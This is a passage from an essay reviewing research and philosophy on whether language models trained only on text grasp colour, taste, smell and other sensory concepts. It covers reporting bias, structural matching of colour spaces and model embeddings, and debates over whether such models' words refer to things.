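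The researchers also ran both tests on plain word counts, converted to pointwise mutual information. The counts predicted coordinates almost as well as the models did, and on the similarity test they reached 0.17 at best. Counting neighbouring words therefore captures some of what the models had learned about colour.

Everyday colour words are an easy case because people use them often and largely agree on what they mean. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected more than 950,000 colours from a website where users invent names such as "mathematically perfect purple". The models' representations of these names matched the colours poorly, and the match worsened as the names became more subjective. Some of that drop may be due to the names themselves, since people might also struggle to guess which shade a stranger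 had in mind.

The same models did surprisingly well when Loyola and colleagues asked them to complete comparisons between colours. Given "rotten meat red" and "ripe red pepper", for instance, a model had to supply "darker". After seeing about ten examples, the models often ranked the right word first out of 81. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models had learned relations among colours from language but could not translate them into positions in colour space. Alternatively, the wording may have been enough to infer the answer, since a reader can guess that something rotten is darker than something ripe without thinking of a particular red.

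### Judging similarity in six senses

Later models could answer questions directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate from 0 to 1 how similar two things were. The six domains were pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note. The models received descriptions of the sounds and flavours, along with three examples of human ratings. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with data from people.

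The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for colour, and the correlation for loudness was also high. Consonants reached 0.57, taste 0.54 and timbre 0.42. A low correlation does not always mean the model did badly. When Marjieh and colleagues split the human ratings of consonants in half, the halves correlated at only 0.46, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. They had no such figure for taste, so it is hard to tell how far the models fell short of people.

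The taste data recorded how often people mistook one of ten flavours for another. The flavours included salt, sugar, the bitter substance quinine, and mixtures such as acid with sugar. Some of the descriptions alone suggest which flavours are similar, such as "sugar" and "artificial sweetener". The models may also have been trained on the earlier publications that the data came from.

Colour presents a comparable difficulty. The models received each colour as a hex code, six characters that state its amounts of red, green and blue light, so they could have found some of the similarities by arithmetic. The pitch results are more persuasive because the human ratings were new and the models reproduced a peculiarity of Western listeners, who hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together. The models' similarity ratings rose at exactly that interval. Closeness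 in pitch alone would not produce this rise, but the models could have learned it from writing about music, which often mentions octaves.

Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether the language of the question made a difference. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue, *siniy*, and light blue, *goluboy*. When asked to name the 330 colour chips in Russian, GPT-4 separated the two much as 51 Russian speakers did, although the colour codes were the same as in the English version. A model's knowledge of colour thus includes the habits of the people who wrote the text, as one would expect if that knowledge comes from their choice of words. GPT-4 did not match people in every respect, however. In English it chose turquoise as the main name for 46 chips, while people did so for 15.

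### Which senses a word brings to mind

Psychologists also ask people how strongly they experience something through each sense. Most people would say they experience thunder mainly by hearing. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 such questions about 4,442 words and compared the answers with two large collections of human ratings. The models at first produced objections that they had no body, so the researchers asked how human beings experience each thing.

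The ratings covered six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and movements of five parts of the body. They also covered seven other features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. On these seven, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the senses and movements together, it was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. Both models' correlations exceeded 0.90 for pleasantness but were only 0.38 and 0.58 for actions of the foot and leg.

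The published version of the study, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added Google's PaLM and Gemini. It also used a fairer standard, testing whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as they agreed with one another. Across four models and seven non-sensory features, the models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons. They met it in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these successes came from GPT-4. When Xu and colleagues compared how each model arranged the words as a whole, OpenAI's models were clearly worst on movement, while Google's did about equally poorly on movement and the senses.

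These ratings measure which senses people associate with a thing, but not what the thing is like. A model could learn that people experience lemons strongly through taste without learning that lemons are sour. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement might be hardest because people may seldom describe how they move, or because concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

A low score can also mean that a model has the information but does not use it well. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings. The correlation between the similarities among English words in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings alone raised it to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of answers for English words.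 But training on questions and answers about the senses helped little when the model had to produce ratings. Smell and taste gained least, with taste going from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training ratings, in which people had scored most words close to zero for taste and smell, so the model had little variation to learn from.

Abstract words show the same gap between having information and using it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. Another model sorted the answers into sensory and bodily experience, emotions and inner states, social matters, and mere verbal associations.

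The best model's answers correlated with people's at 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. In a second experiment, the figures were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions, and larger models did not do reliably better. The human figures compare group averages, and one person would match the average less well, so a model's score is probably closer to an individual's. But the models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, which is hard to explain by chance.

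Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, touch and emotion. The best correlation was about 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. They also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these dimensions. Strengthening a feature made a model produce more properties of the matching kind. The models could therefore connect abstract words with experience when asked, but did not do it the way people do when unprompted. Similarly, blind people may know that bananas are yellow but, unlike sighted people, give colour little weight when comparing objects.

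### Taste and smell

Smell is a harder test than colour because people write about it less. *AromaGen* (2026), which describes a system for producing smells from language, cites studies in which English speakers rarely talked about odours, had few words for them, and struggled to name familiar ones. Describing a smell only as "like coffee" identifies its source but gives very little information about how it compares with other smells.

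Text still carries some information about smell. *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (2026) summarises work by Kurfali and colleagues, who compared three generations of language models, from early word vectors to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, in nearly 200 configurations. They concluded that large models can infer words for odours. But *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in such work GPT-4o matched similarity judgements that people had made about words. It is easier to learn from text how similar people find the words "lemon" and "lime" than how similar they find the smells of two unlabelled bottles.

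The benchmark has 1,010 questions in eight categories that test factual knowledge of smells, including how molecules smell. Its makers say it is the first systematic test of such knowledge using questions with objectively correct answers. In an experiment called Sniff AI, which *AromaGen* also describes, people smelled a scent and described it, and a model tried to identify the scent from the description. The model succeeded with some scents but not others, and overall agreement was limited. Some of the failures may have come from the descriptions, since the model had no other information about the scent.

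Researchers have nevertheless begun to use models in place of panels of human smellers and tasters, whose judgements are hard to collect in large numbers. *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* (2026) asked a model to act as a connoisseur and give ten adjectives for the smell of roasted pistachio, then to act as a chef and give ten for its taste. A model might combine remarks about pistachios that no single writer had put together, but it has no way to report a note of the flavour that nobody has ever put into words, directly or indirectly.

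Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the possibility that the neglect of taste and smell starts with people, whose concepts may draw heavily on sight, then on hearing, and hardly at all on some other senses. If so, a model that knows little about odours would miss less of what people normally mean by their words than one might think, though it would still miss what they notice when they smell something.

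### Where text misleads

Text can also systematically misrepresent the world, even when nobody writes anything false, because people mention what is unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. A farmer will probably call a white sheep just a sheep, but he may well mention the colour of a black one. Someone who learned about sheep only by counting how often each colour was mentioned could conclude that most are black. Linguists call this reporting bias.

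In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) measured how text can misrepresent the usual colours of objects. In a large collection of books, "green banana" occurs more than four times as often as "yellow banana". For comparison, the researchers asked people how often each of 521 familiar objects comes in each of 11 colours. They then sorted the objects into three groups: those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be almost any colour, such as shirts.

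In the books, a colour word came directly before an object's name 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, 9.7% for objects with a few, and 20.3% for objects that could be almost any colour. Writers thus mention colour least when it is most predictable, which is also when a learner could most easily memorise it. Text-only models of the time, such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa, gave the right main colour for only about 34% to 43% of the single-colour objects. Their estimates were closer to the colours in the text than to the colours people reported.

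Reporting bias need not stop every language model from learning what colour things are. Children's books say that bananas are yellow, and people call other things "banana yellow". A larger model can learn from these rarer sentences, and from how often "green" appears with "unripe". The results from 2021 are a poor guide to what current models know about bananas. The bias should have more effect where few such sentences exist to correct it, as may be the case with the colours of obscure animals, the smell of a room, or the way people shift their weight as they stand up.

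### What images add

Pictures can supply some of what writers leave out, because a camera records the colour of a sheep even if no one would mention it. Paik and colleagues compared the text-only models with CLIP, which had learned to match images with their captions. Training on images reduced the effect of reporting bias but did not remove it. Photographs are also biased, because people choose what to photograph and lighting changes the colours, so the researchers relied on human ratings rather than counting the colours in pictures.

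The early study by Xu and colleagues found large differences between GPT-3.5, which had learned from text, and GPT-4, which had also learned from images. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for how strongly people experience things by sight, and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a word is to picture. Their later study found that GPT-4 had improved most on the features that go along with sight in human ratings. The strength of a feature's link to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Google's models. GPT-4's ratings of touch improved as well, perhaps because people can often see that a thing is rough.

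However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its training on images, and OpenAI had not published enough about either model to separate the causes. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, which suggests that better training on text caused it. The two results may be compatible, because photographs show which things people see and what those things look like, but a model does not need that knowledge to compare two colour codes.

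A photograph of a lemon doesn't show how it tastes or smells, or how much effort it takes to squeeze. A model may still learn about these indirectly, by recognising lemons in pictures and connecting them with what people have written about sourness. Ciaccio and Rinaldi propose testing models that process sounds or odours to find out how much each sense adds. Until a model has some such input, it can learn about sourness only from people who tasted something and described it.

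## What the relations among concepts can fix on their own

Someone who learns about colours from words mostly learns their relational structure, which is the pattern of similarities and differences among them, apart from what each colour is in itself. One proposal is that someone who has never experienced colour might recover the whole pattern, and that the pattern might be enough to identify every colour in it.

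Jackson's Mary can illustrate the proposal. Suppose she has memorised how different every pair of colours looks to people with normal sight. When she leaves her black-and-white room, someone shows her a few dozen coloured patches without naming them. She doesn't recognise red, but she can judge which patches look alike. If there is only one way to match the patches to the pattern she memorised, she can work out which one is red, even without a familiar object such as a tomato to help her. Whether there is only one way depends on the shape of the pattern.

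### Four colours on a square

Imagine a creature that sees only red, yellow, green and blue, which for it lie, in that order, at the corners of a square. Neighbouring corners are 1 apart and opposite corners about 1.4 apart.

There are 24 ways to put four names on the four corners of a square. Turning the square by a quarter, a half or three-quarters of a full turn moves every name but changes no distance. The four ways of flipping it over don't change any distance either. With the original labelling, that makes eight that fit the distances. The other sixteen get some distance wrong. If someone exchanged only red and yellow, for example, red would be opposite blue when it should be next to it. Someone who knew only the distances could never tell which corner was red, because every corner has two near neighbours and one far one.

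Now suppose that all six distances are different, as in this invented table.

| | yellow | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| yellow | | 4 | 9 |
| green | | | 6 |

A learner who knows this table meets four unnamed patches and measures how far apart they are. One patch is in both the farthest pair, at distance 9, and the closest pair, at distance 4, so it must be yellow. The patch at distance 9 from it must then be blue, the patch at distance 4 must be green, and the remaining patch must be red.

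### The inverted spectrum

Locke considered the possibility that a violet looks to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. The two men would never find out, because they would use the same names for the same flowers. In the usual modern version of this inverted spectrum, red looks to you the way green looks to me, and your other colours are swapped too, so we still agree about every similarity and difference between colours.

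Creatures with the square colour space could differ in this way, because exchanging red and green is one of the eight labellings that fit. Human colour space is less symmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone whose yellow and blue had changed places would disagree with everyone else about which is lighter. An exchange of red and green is harder to rule out. In "Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint" (1999), the psychologist Stephen Palmer pointed out that English has basic names for several colours related to red, such as orange, pink and purple, but none for the corresponding colours related to green. If these names reflect how colours look, we could detect the exchange.

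A lopsided colour space rules out only a reshuffle, in which you have the same colour experiences as I do but get them from different objects. You might still have experiences that I have never had, related to one another exactly as mine are. The philosopher Keith Allen argues along these lines in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that if you see red differently from me, you see every other colour differently too, and the structure can still be the same. Someone who believes that a colour experience is nothing more than its place in the structure would reply that this describes no real difference. Measuring the structure more accurately would not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what experiences are.

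### Matching without labels

People's ratings are never exact, so two people's tables of distances will not agree perfectly even if they see colours alike. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment looks for the pairing that makes two tables disagree least:

GWD = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the first table, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the second. Γᵢₖ is the weight that the program gives to pairing i with k. If it pairs i with k and j with l, Dᵢⱼ should equal D′ₖₗ, so the formula squares any difference between them and adds up the results. The weights for each item must add up to a fixed total, which prevents the program from pairing everything with a single item.

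The method takes two tables of distances, without names, and produces a table of pairings, Γ, and a number that measures the remaining disagreement. If both tables are the one above, the squared differences over the six distances add up to 0 for the right pairing. Exchanging red and green gives 4, because four distances are each wrong by 1, and exchanging red and yellow gives 40. With small errors in the ratings, the red–green exchange could give a lower total than the right pairing, so the method works only if the pattern is clearly lopsided.

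Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied the method to ratings of how different 93 colours look, given by 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, mostly red-green. The number of ways to pair 93 colours with 93 colours has 145 digits, so no computer can try them all. The researchers started the search 200 times with different settings and kept the result with the least disagreement. They used the colours' names only afterwards, to count how many pairings were right.

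Each person had rated at most 162 of the 4,371 colour pairs, too few for a full table, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. Between two groups with normal colour vision, the program matched a colour with itself 51% of the time, and the right colour was among its five best candidates 94% of the time. Guessing would give about 1% and 5%. The program matched two colour-blind groups about equally well. Between a colour-blind group and a group with normal vision, the figures were 3.8% and 11.7%.

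The tables for colour-blind groups and other groups were still fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.66 in one example. Kawakita and colleagues think a local difference probably prevented the match, since reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others. The successful matches are some evidence that human colour space is lopsided, because in a symmetrical pattern wrong pairings would fit as well as the right one. But part of the lopsidedness could come from the choice of colours, if the 93 covered some regions more densely than others.

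An earlier study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), compared people with language models. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the colours as hex codes and asked for the same kind of ratings. They also calculated distances between the colours directly from the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB) and in CIELAB, the colour space based on human vision. The table compares each set of ratings or distances with the ratings from people with normal colour vision.

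| Source of distances | Correlation with people | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

CIELAB correlated with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 did, but it matched only 4 of 93 colours, while GPT-4 matched 85. So a measure can correlate highly with people's ratings and still lack the detail needed to identify individual items. The result also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply calculated distances from the colour codes with one of these two formulas.

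GPT-4's score does not mean that it resembles people more closely than they resemble one another, because the human table in this study averaged the answers of all 426 people, while each table in the later study came from 128 and was noisier. GPT-4 may also have learned from images. GPT-3.5 is better evidence of what can be learned from text alone. It paired only 11 colours correctly, though its mistakes were often between similar colours.

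### Translating between the representations of text models

The same idea works on a larger scale in machines. A text embedding model represents a whole passage as a long list of numbers, which are the passage's coordinates in the model's space. The lists from two such models usually can't be compared directly, because if one model puts passages about football in one corner of its space, the other may put them anywhere.

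Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator called vec2vec that converts one model's lists into another's. They used lists for a million passages from each model, with no passage appearing in both sets. They trained the translator to meet several requirements at once. Its translated lists had to be hard for a second network to distinguish from genuine ones. A list converted into the other space and back had to return to where it started. Passages that were close together or far apart had to remain so after translation.

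Jha and colleagues tested the result by translating new passages and checking whether each translation was closest, out of 8,192 candidates, to the second model's own list for that passage. This was true for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of models. The relations among passages and the round trip were equally necessary for the match. When the researchers dropped the demand about distances, the figure for one pair fell from 91% to zero.

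Translation was less reliable on text other than the Wikipedia-based text used for training. On medical records, success ranged from 1% to 100% across pairs of models. With CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

Jha and colleagues see their findings as compelling evidence that text models share one underlying structure. But these models were all trained on human writing, so the common structure could reflect how people write about the world more than the world itself. Models trained on different kinds of data provide a better test.

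### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks represent the world in more similar ways as they grow more capable, whatever data they learn from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one reality. If the hypothesis is right, a capable model that learned only from text would learn much the same structure as one that learned only from pictures.

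To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, so if two of the ten match, the score is 0.2. Stronger language models scored higher.

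*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike. When representations have many numbers and the sample is small, some measures give high scores to unrelated sets. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best pair of layers, so larger models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure the scores that arise by chance, then corrected for them. Most of the convergence in the overall layout disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances between them did not.

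*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns against concluding that models agree on detail and disagree only on the large picture, because the measures being compared differ in two ways at once. Some cover small neighbourhoods and others the whole layout, and some compare rankings while others compare distances. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement that remains is coarse. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a car's ten nearest neighbours may resemble it only in being vehicles.

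In a collection of millions of pictures with captions, a vision model can reasonably match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model just as reasonably matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model about nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same kind kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers compared more neighbours as the collection grew, agreement between pictures and text stayed stable, as one would expect if the models shared broad categories.

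Missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to fully explain the disagreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, and agreement between the two kinds of model stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By then it had reached 83% to 92% of the agreement among vision models on a measure dominated by the broad layout, but only 51% to 58% on one that compares the full ordering of similarities. The vision models agreed among themselves about the finer ordering, and so did the language models, so the two kinds had organised the detail differently rather than merely storing noise.

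*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) partly supports Huh's claim. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models. Herbst and colleagues found that the trend persisted when they used detailed human captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test, and at 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. The correlation was weaker with noisy captions, and agreement showed no clear relation to scores on mathematical problems.

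Herbst and colleagues also found scores above 0.3 between vision and language models that had never learned together. These scores were higher than CLIP's, even though CLIP was trained on pictures with captions. Pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But these comparisons used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they do not answer the objection about detail. The evidence for a common set of broad categories, and perhaps for a closer match between stronger models, is better than the evidence for a single representation of the world.

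Koepke and colleagues compare the situation to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal has its own *Umwelt*, the world as that animal senses it. A tick and a bat can live in the same wood and notice different things there. If text and pictures lead networks to organise details differently, a learner with only human text might share its teachers' categories but group the members of each category differently.

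### Newman's objection

Even a perfect match of structure may be less informative than it appears. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from perception, not what its parts are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in "Mr. Russell's 'Causal Theory of Perception'" (1928) that we would then know almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of members can have any structure.

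We can call four coins red, yellow, green and blue, and define the "distance" between any two as the number in the table above. Under that relation, the coins have the same structure as the four colours, although nothing about them resembles a colour. The same could be done with any four objects. So if all we know about four hidden things is that some relation or other gives them this structure, we know only that there are four of them. Russell conceded this in a letter to Newman.

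The usual reply is to restrict which relations count. Someone made up the "distances" between the coins, whereas orange looks more like red than like blue whether or not anyone writes it down. Russell wrote that he had always assumed some continuity in space and time between perceptions and the physical world, which would give him relations of the right sort. David Lewis later argued that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities, and that our words refer to the natural ones where possible. With this kind of restriction, a claim about structure can be false, so it tells us something.

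The restriction means that a learner needs to know both the structure and which relation it describes, and the structure alone does not reveal the relation. Newman foresaw a reply of this kind and doubted that anyone could identify the important relations without going beyond structure.

In the colour experiments, the researchers asked everyone about the same relation, how different two colours are. Inside a neural network, it is less obvious which relation to compare. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes comparing models by many criteria, such as whether they give items the same neighbours or the same distances, and describing what two models share as the set of criteria they both meet. Gröger and colleagues' models met the criterion for neighbours but not the one for distances, so whether they had "the same structure" depended on which relation was compared.

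### What a matching pattern leaves open

Structure can fix which item has which place if the relation is settled, the pattern is asymmetrical and the measurements are precise enough. Mary could name her colour patches this way. A blind person who gained sight might do the same once she could compare colours reliably, although nobody has tested this.

A structural match does not settle which experiences occupy the places in the structure. Kawakita and colleagues call a match necessary, but not sufficient, for two people to have the same experiences. They offer their own result with GPT-4 as a warning, since its structure matched people's but they do not conclude that it experiences colour. They suspect that a failed match is stronger evidence, because people whose structures differ would have to have different experiences. That inference also needs care, because ratings can reflect what people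 know about colours as well as how the colours look to them.

An incomplete pattern is often the more immediate problem for learners with only text. Abdou and colleagues found that, in their text-only models, words for warm colours fitted human colour space better than words for cool ones, and colour words that tended to occur in set combinations fitted it less well.

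## Whether a learner from text alone knows what its words are about

Suppose a language model that has learned only from text writes "saffron tastes bitter". The sentence is true, and the model may also represent bitter things in the right relation to sweet and salty ones. But philosophers disagree about whether its word "saffron" is about saffron. The disagreement is easier to follow if one distinguishes between reference, understanding and acquaintance.

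A small child who repeats the sentence she heard from her grandmother is referring to saffron, because if she said "sweet" by mistake, she would be saying something false about saffron. She may understand very little of the sentence. A food chemist born without a sense of taste understands it well enough to name the compound responsible for the taste and to warn a cook against adding too much saffron. But he lacks acquaintance with the taste, the knowledge that comes from having tasted it. A diner who has eaten saffron rice has that acquaintance, even if she has never heard the word "saffron".

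### Symbols and nothing else

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes, to choose which characters to pass back. His answers read like a native speaker's. If someone asks how saffron tastes, he sends out the characters for "saffron tastes bitter" without knowing that the question was about food. He would be doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

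According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. But running the program in his head might produce a second mind, which could understand Chinese even if he didn't.

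The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle says that a man inside the robot would only receive more characters, and wouldn't know that some of them came from the camera. He also points out that anyone who relies on the robot has conceded that handling symbols isn't enough. This concession matters more for a text-only model, which has no camera or arms.

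Harnad took up Searle's argument in the paper where he compared such a machine to someone learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that he asks a narrower question than Searle, namely how a machine's symbols could mean something without a person to interpret them, whether or not the machine understands anything. He was also more hopeful than Searle, because he thought a machine could connect its elementary words to perception. It would store copies of the patterns that things project onto its senses and pick out the features that separate horses, for example, from everything else.

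This base vocabulary can be small. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues found in "The Latent Structure of Dictionaries" (2016) that about 1% of a dictionary's words were enough to define all the others. A learner who already understood "dried", "red" and "crocus" could learn "saffron" from a definition. "Bitter" more likely belongs in the base, so the learner would probably have to taste something bitter. A text-only model has the whole dictionary but has never perceived anything its words stand for.

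Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that Harnad's remedy works, because an inner picture of a horse is one more representation, and something has to make it a picture of horses. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect "saffron" with the look of the threads and the movements of a cook's hand, but it would have only recordings, much as a language model has only text. A defender of Harnad could answer that his learner deals with actual horses and finds out when it has mistaken a cow for one. That seems right, but it means the picture is about horses because of the learner's history with them, which is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's own proposal.

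Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). They imagine two English speakers who live alone on neighbouring islands and write to each other by telegraph over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in place of the other, and it manages small talk. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks, and she asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will be unable to help, because it does not know what "bear" and "stick" stand for.

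They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a learner given only the expressions cannot work out what speakers intend by them.

When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, its replies were useless. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that later models often give plausible answers, so in their version of the story the octopus may never fail and the islanders may never notice. A language model also has far more to learn from than the octopus, since the islanders might never have mentioned bears before. The prediction about performance has held up badly, but the claim about meaning is harder to test, because someone can accept that the octopus gives perfect advice and still doubt that its words are about bears.

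### Meaning from inferences

In "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning doesn't have to begin with reference, because a concept gets much of its meaning from its role in relation to other concepts in the same mind. This account is plausible for a word such as "justice", which has no object to point to. It also explains how "the morning star" and "the evening star" can differ in meaning although both refer to Venus.

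On this account, a model understands "saffron tastes bitter" if its internal states are related in the right ways. It should be able to infer that doubling the saffron could spoil a rice pudding and that honey might help. Knowing that a model learned by predicting words is not enough to tell whether its states are related in these ways, so Piantadosi and Hill want researchers to examine those relations. In the experiments described earlier, text-only models had a weaker grasp of taste than of pitch or colour, so such a model might understand "saffron" better than "bitter".

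Coelho Mollo and Millière object, much as Newman did to Russell, that nothing inside a web of ideas determines whether it is the one that fits our world. They allow that words such as "and" and "or" may be exceptions, because their meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they support. Piantadosi and Hill can accept most of this, since they don't claim that a word's role settles what it refers to. Their account then supports a claim about understanding but doesn't explain how the word "saffron" is connected to actual saffron.

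### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. He argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on people in his community who could tell the trees apart. Saul Kripke gave a related account of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker along a chain that leads back to the baby. Philosophers call such views externalist, because what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind.

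Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply these ideas to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They describe Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, although the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His sentence is about Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants whose tracks in the sand happened to spell the same sentence would not have said anything about anyone, because they have no such connection to Peano.

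A model trained on the sentence Luke read learned the word the same way he did. Bender and Koller's octopus has only the forms of words, but according to Mandelkern and Linzen, those forms have histories that can fix what they refer to, even if the learner doesn't know the histories. Putnam illustrated this with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water", but the word would have referred to a different liquid on each planet.

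So if a model wrote that saffron tastes of mint, it would be wrong about saffron, just as Luke was wrong about Peano. A sceptic could reply that the mistake exists only for a reader who knows what saffron is. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether the model's word refers to saffron depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They consider its ordinary-looking conversation some evidence that it does, but not proof.

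The main difficulty is intention. Kripke required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear about Napoleon and decide to call your pet aardvark "Napoleon", your use of the name is no longer part of the chain leading back to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) builds on this requirement, arguing that words have a literal meaning only if they are used with certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. It replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that their view does not follow directly from externalism. Kripke and Putnam showed that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but Luke still intends to refer to him.

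Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated part of this. They agree that a speaker may need some intention to use a word as others do, but only the implicit kind that we attribute to a child who has never thought about reference. They leave open whether a model has even that. Their thought experiment doesn't help much with that question. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he learns to write competently on it. Most people would say he can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, and we naturally assume he has intentions, so his case is better evidence that reference doesn't require senses than that it doesn't require intentions.

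One response is to deny that a machine's words must meet the same conditions as a human's to refer to things. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that many mechanisms can connect words with things, and that there could be others nobody knows of. Mandelkern and Linzen also mention a proposal by Lederman and Mahowald, who think models' words refer even though models are outside our speech communities, because the models are sensitive to whether the text they learn from is intelligible.

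### Reference from what training rewards

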